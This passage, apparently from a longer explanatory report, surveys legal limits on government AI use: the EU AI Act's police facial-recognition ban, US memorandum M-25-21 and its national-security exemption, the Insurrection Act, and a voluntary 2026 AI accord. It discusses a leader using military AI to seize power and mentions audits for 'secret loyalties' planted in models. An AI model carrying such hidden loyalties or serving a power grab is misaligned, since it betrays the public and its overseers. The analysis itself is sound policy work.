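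The Act is stricter with the police. Since February 2025 it has banned live facial recognition for law enforcement in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing an imminent terrorist attack or locating suspects in serious crimes. Police normally need approval from a court or an independent authority first, but in an emergency they can start without it and apply within 24 hours. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

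The Act thus limits police more than soldiers or spies. The Chemical Weapons Convention does the opposite with tear gas, which it bans as a method of warfare but lets police use. The Act would do little to stop a leader who used military AI to seize power.

American federal rules have a similar gap. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a memorandum, M-25-21, on how civilian agencies should use AI. It gave agencies a year to test systems that significantly affect people's rights or safety, assess the likely harm and arrange human oversight. They must stop using any system that does not meet these requirements. The rules cover domestic uses such as identifying suspects, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive them. They do not cover national security systems, which include those for intelligence work and military command. Because the memorandum is executive policy, a president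 can also replace it without a vote in Congress, just as it replaced a Biden administration memorandum that was barely a year old.

Older American laws apply whatever technology the government uses. The Constitution limits searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally forbids soldiers to enforce civilian law. But the Insurrection Act lets a president use troops at home in some emergencies. Davidson told AXRP that it might be completely legal to program military robots simply to follow the commander-in-chief's instructions.

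On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to "self-police" how they develop AI. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor could help uncover secret loyalties if a company allowed a deep enough inspection, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump also said he would choose who oversees it, which makes it a poor check on a president. None of its reported terms limits how the government may use the companies' models on its own citizens.
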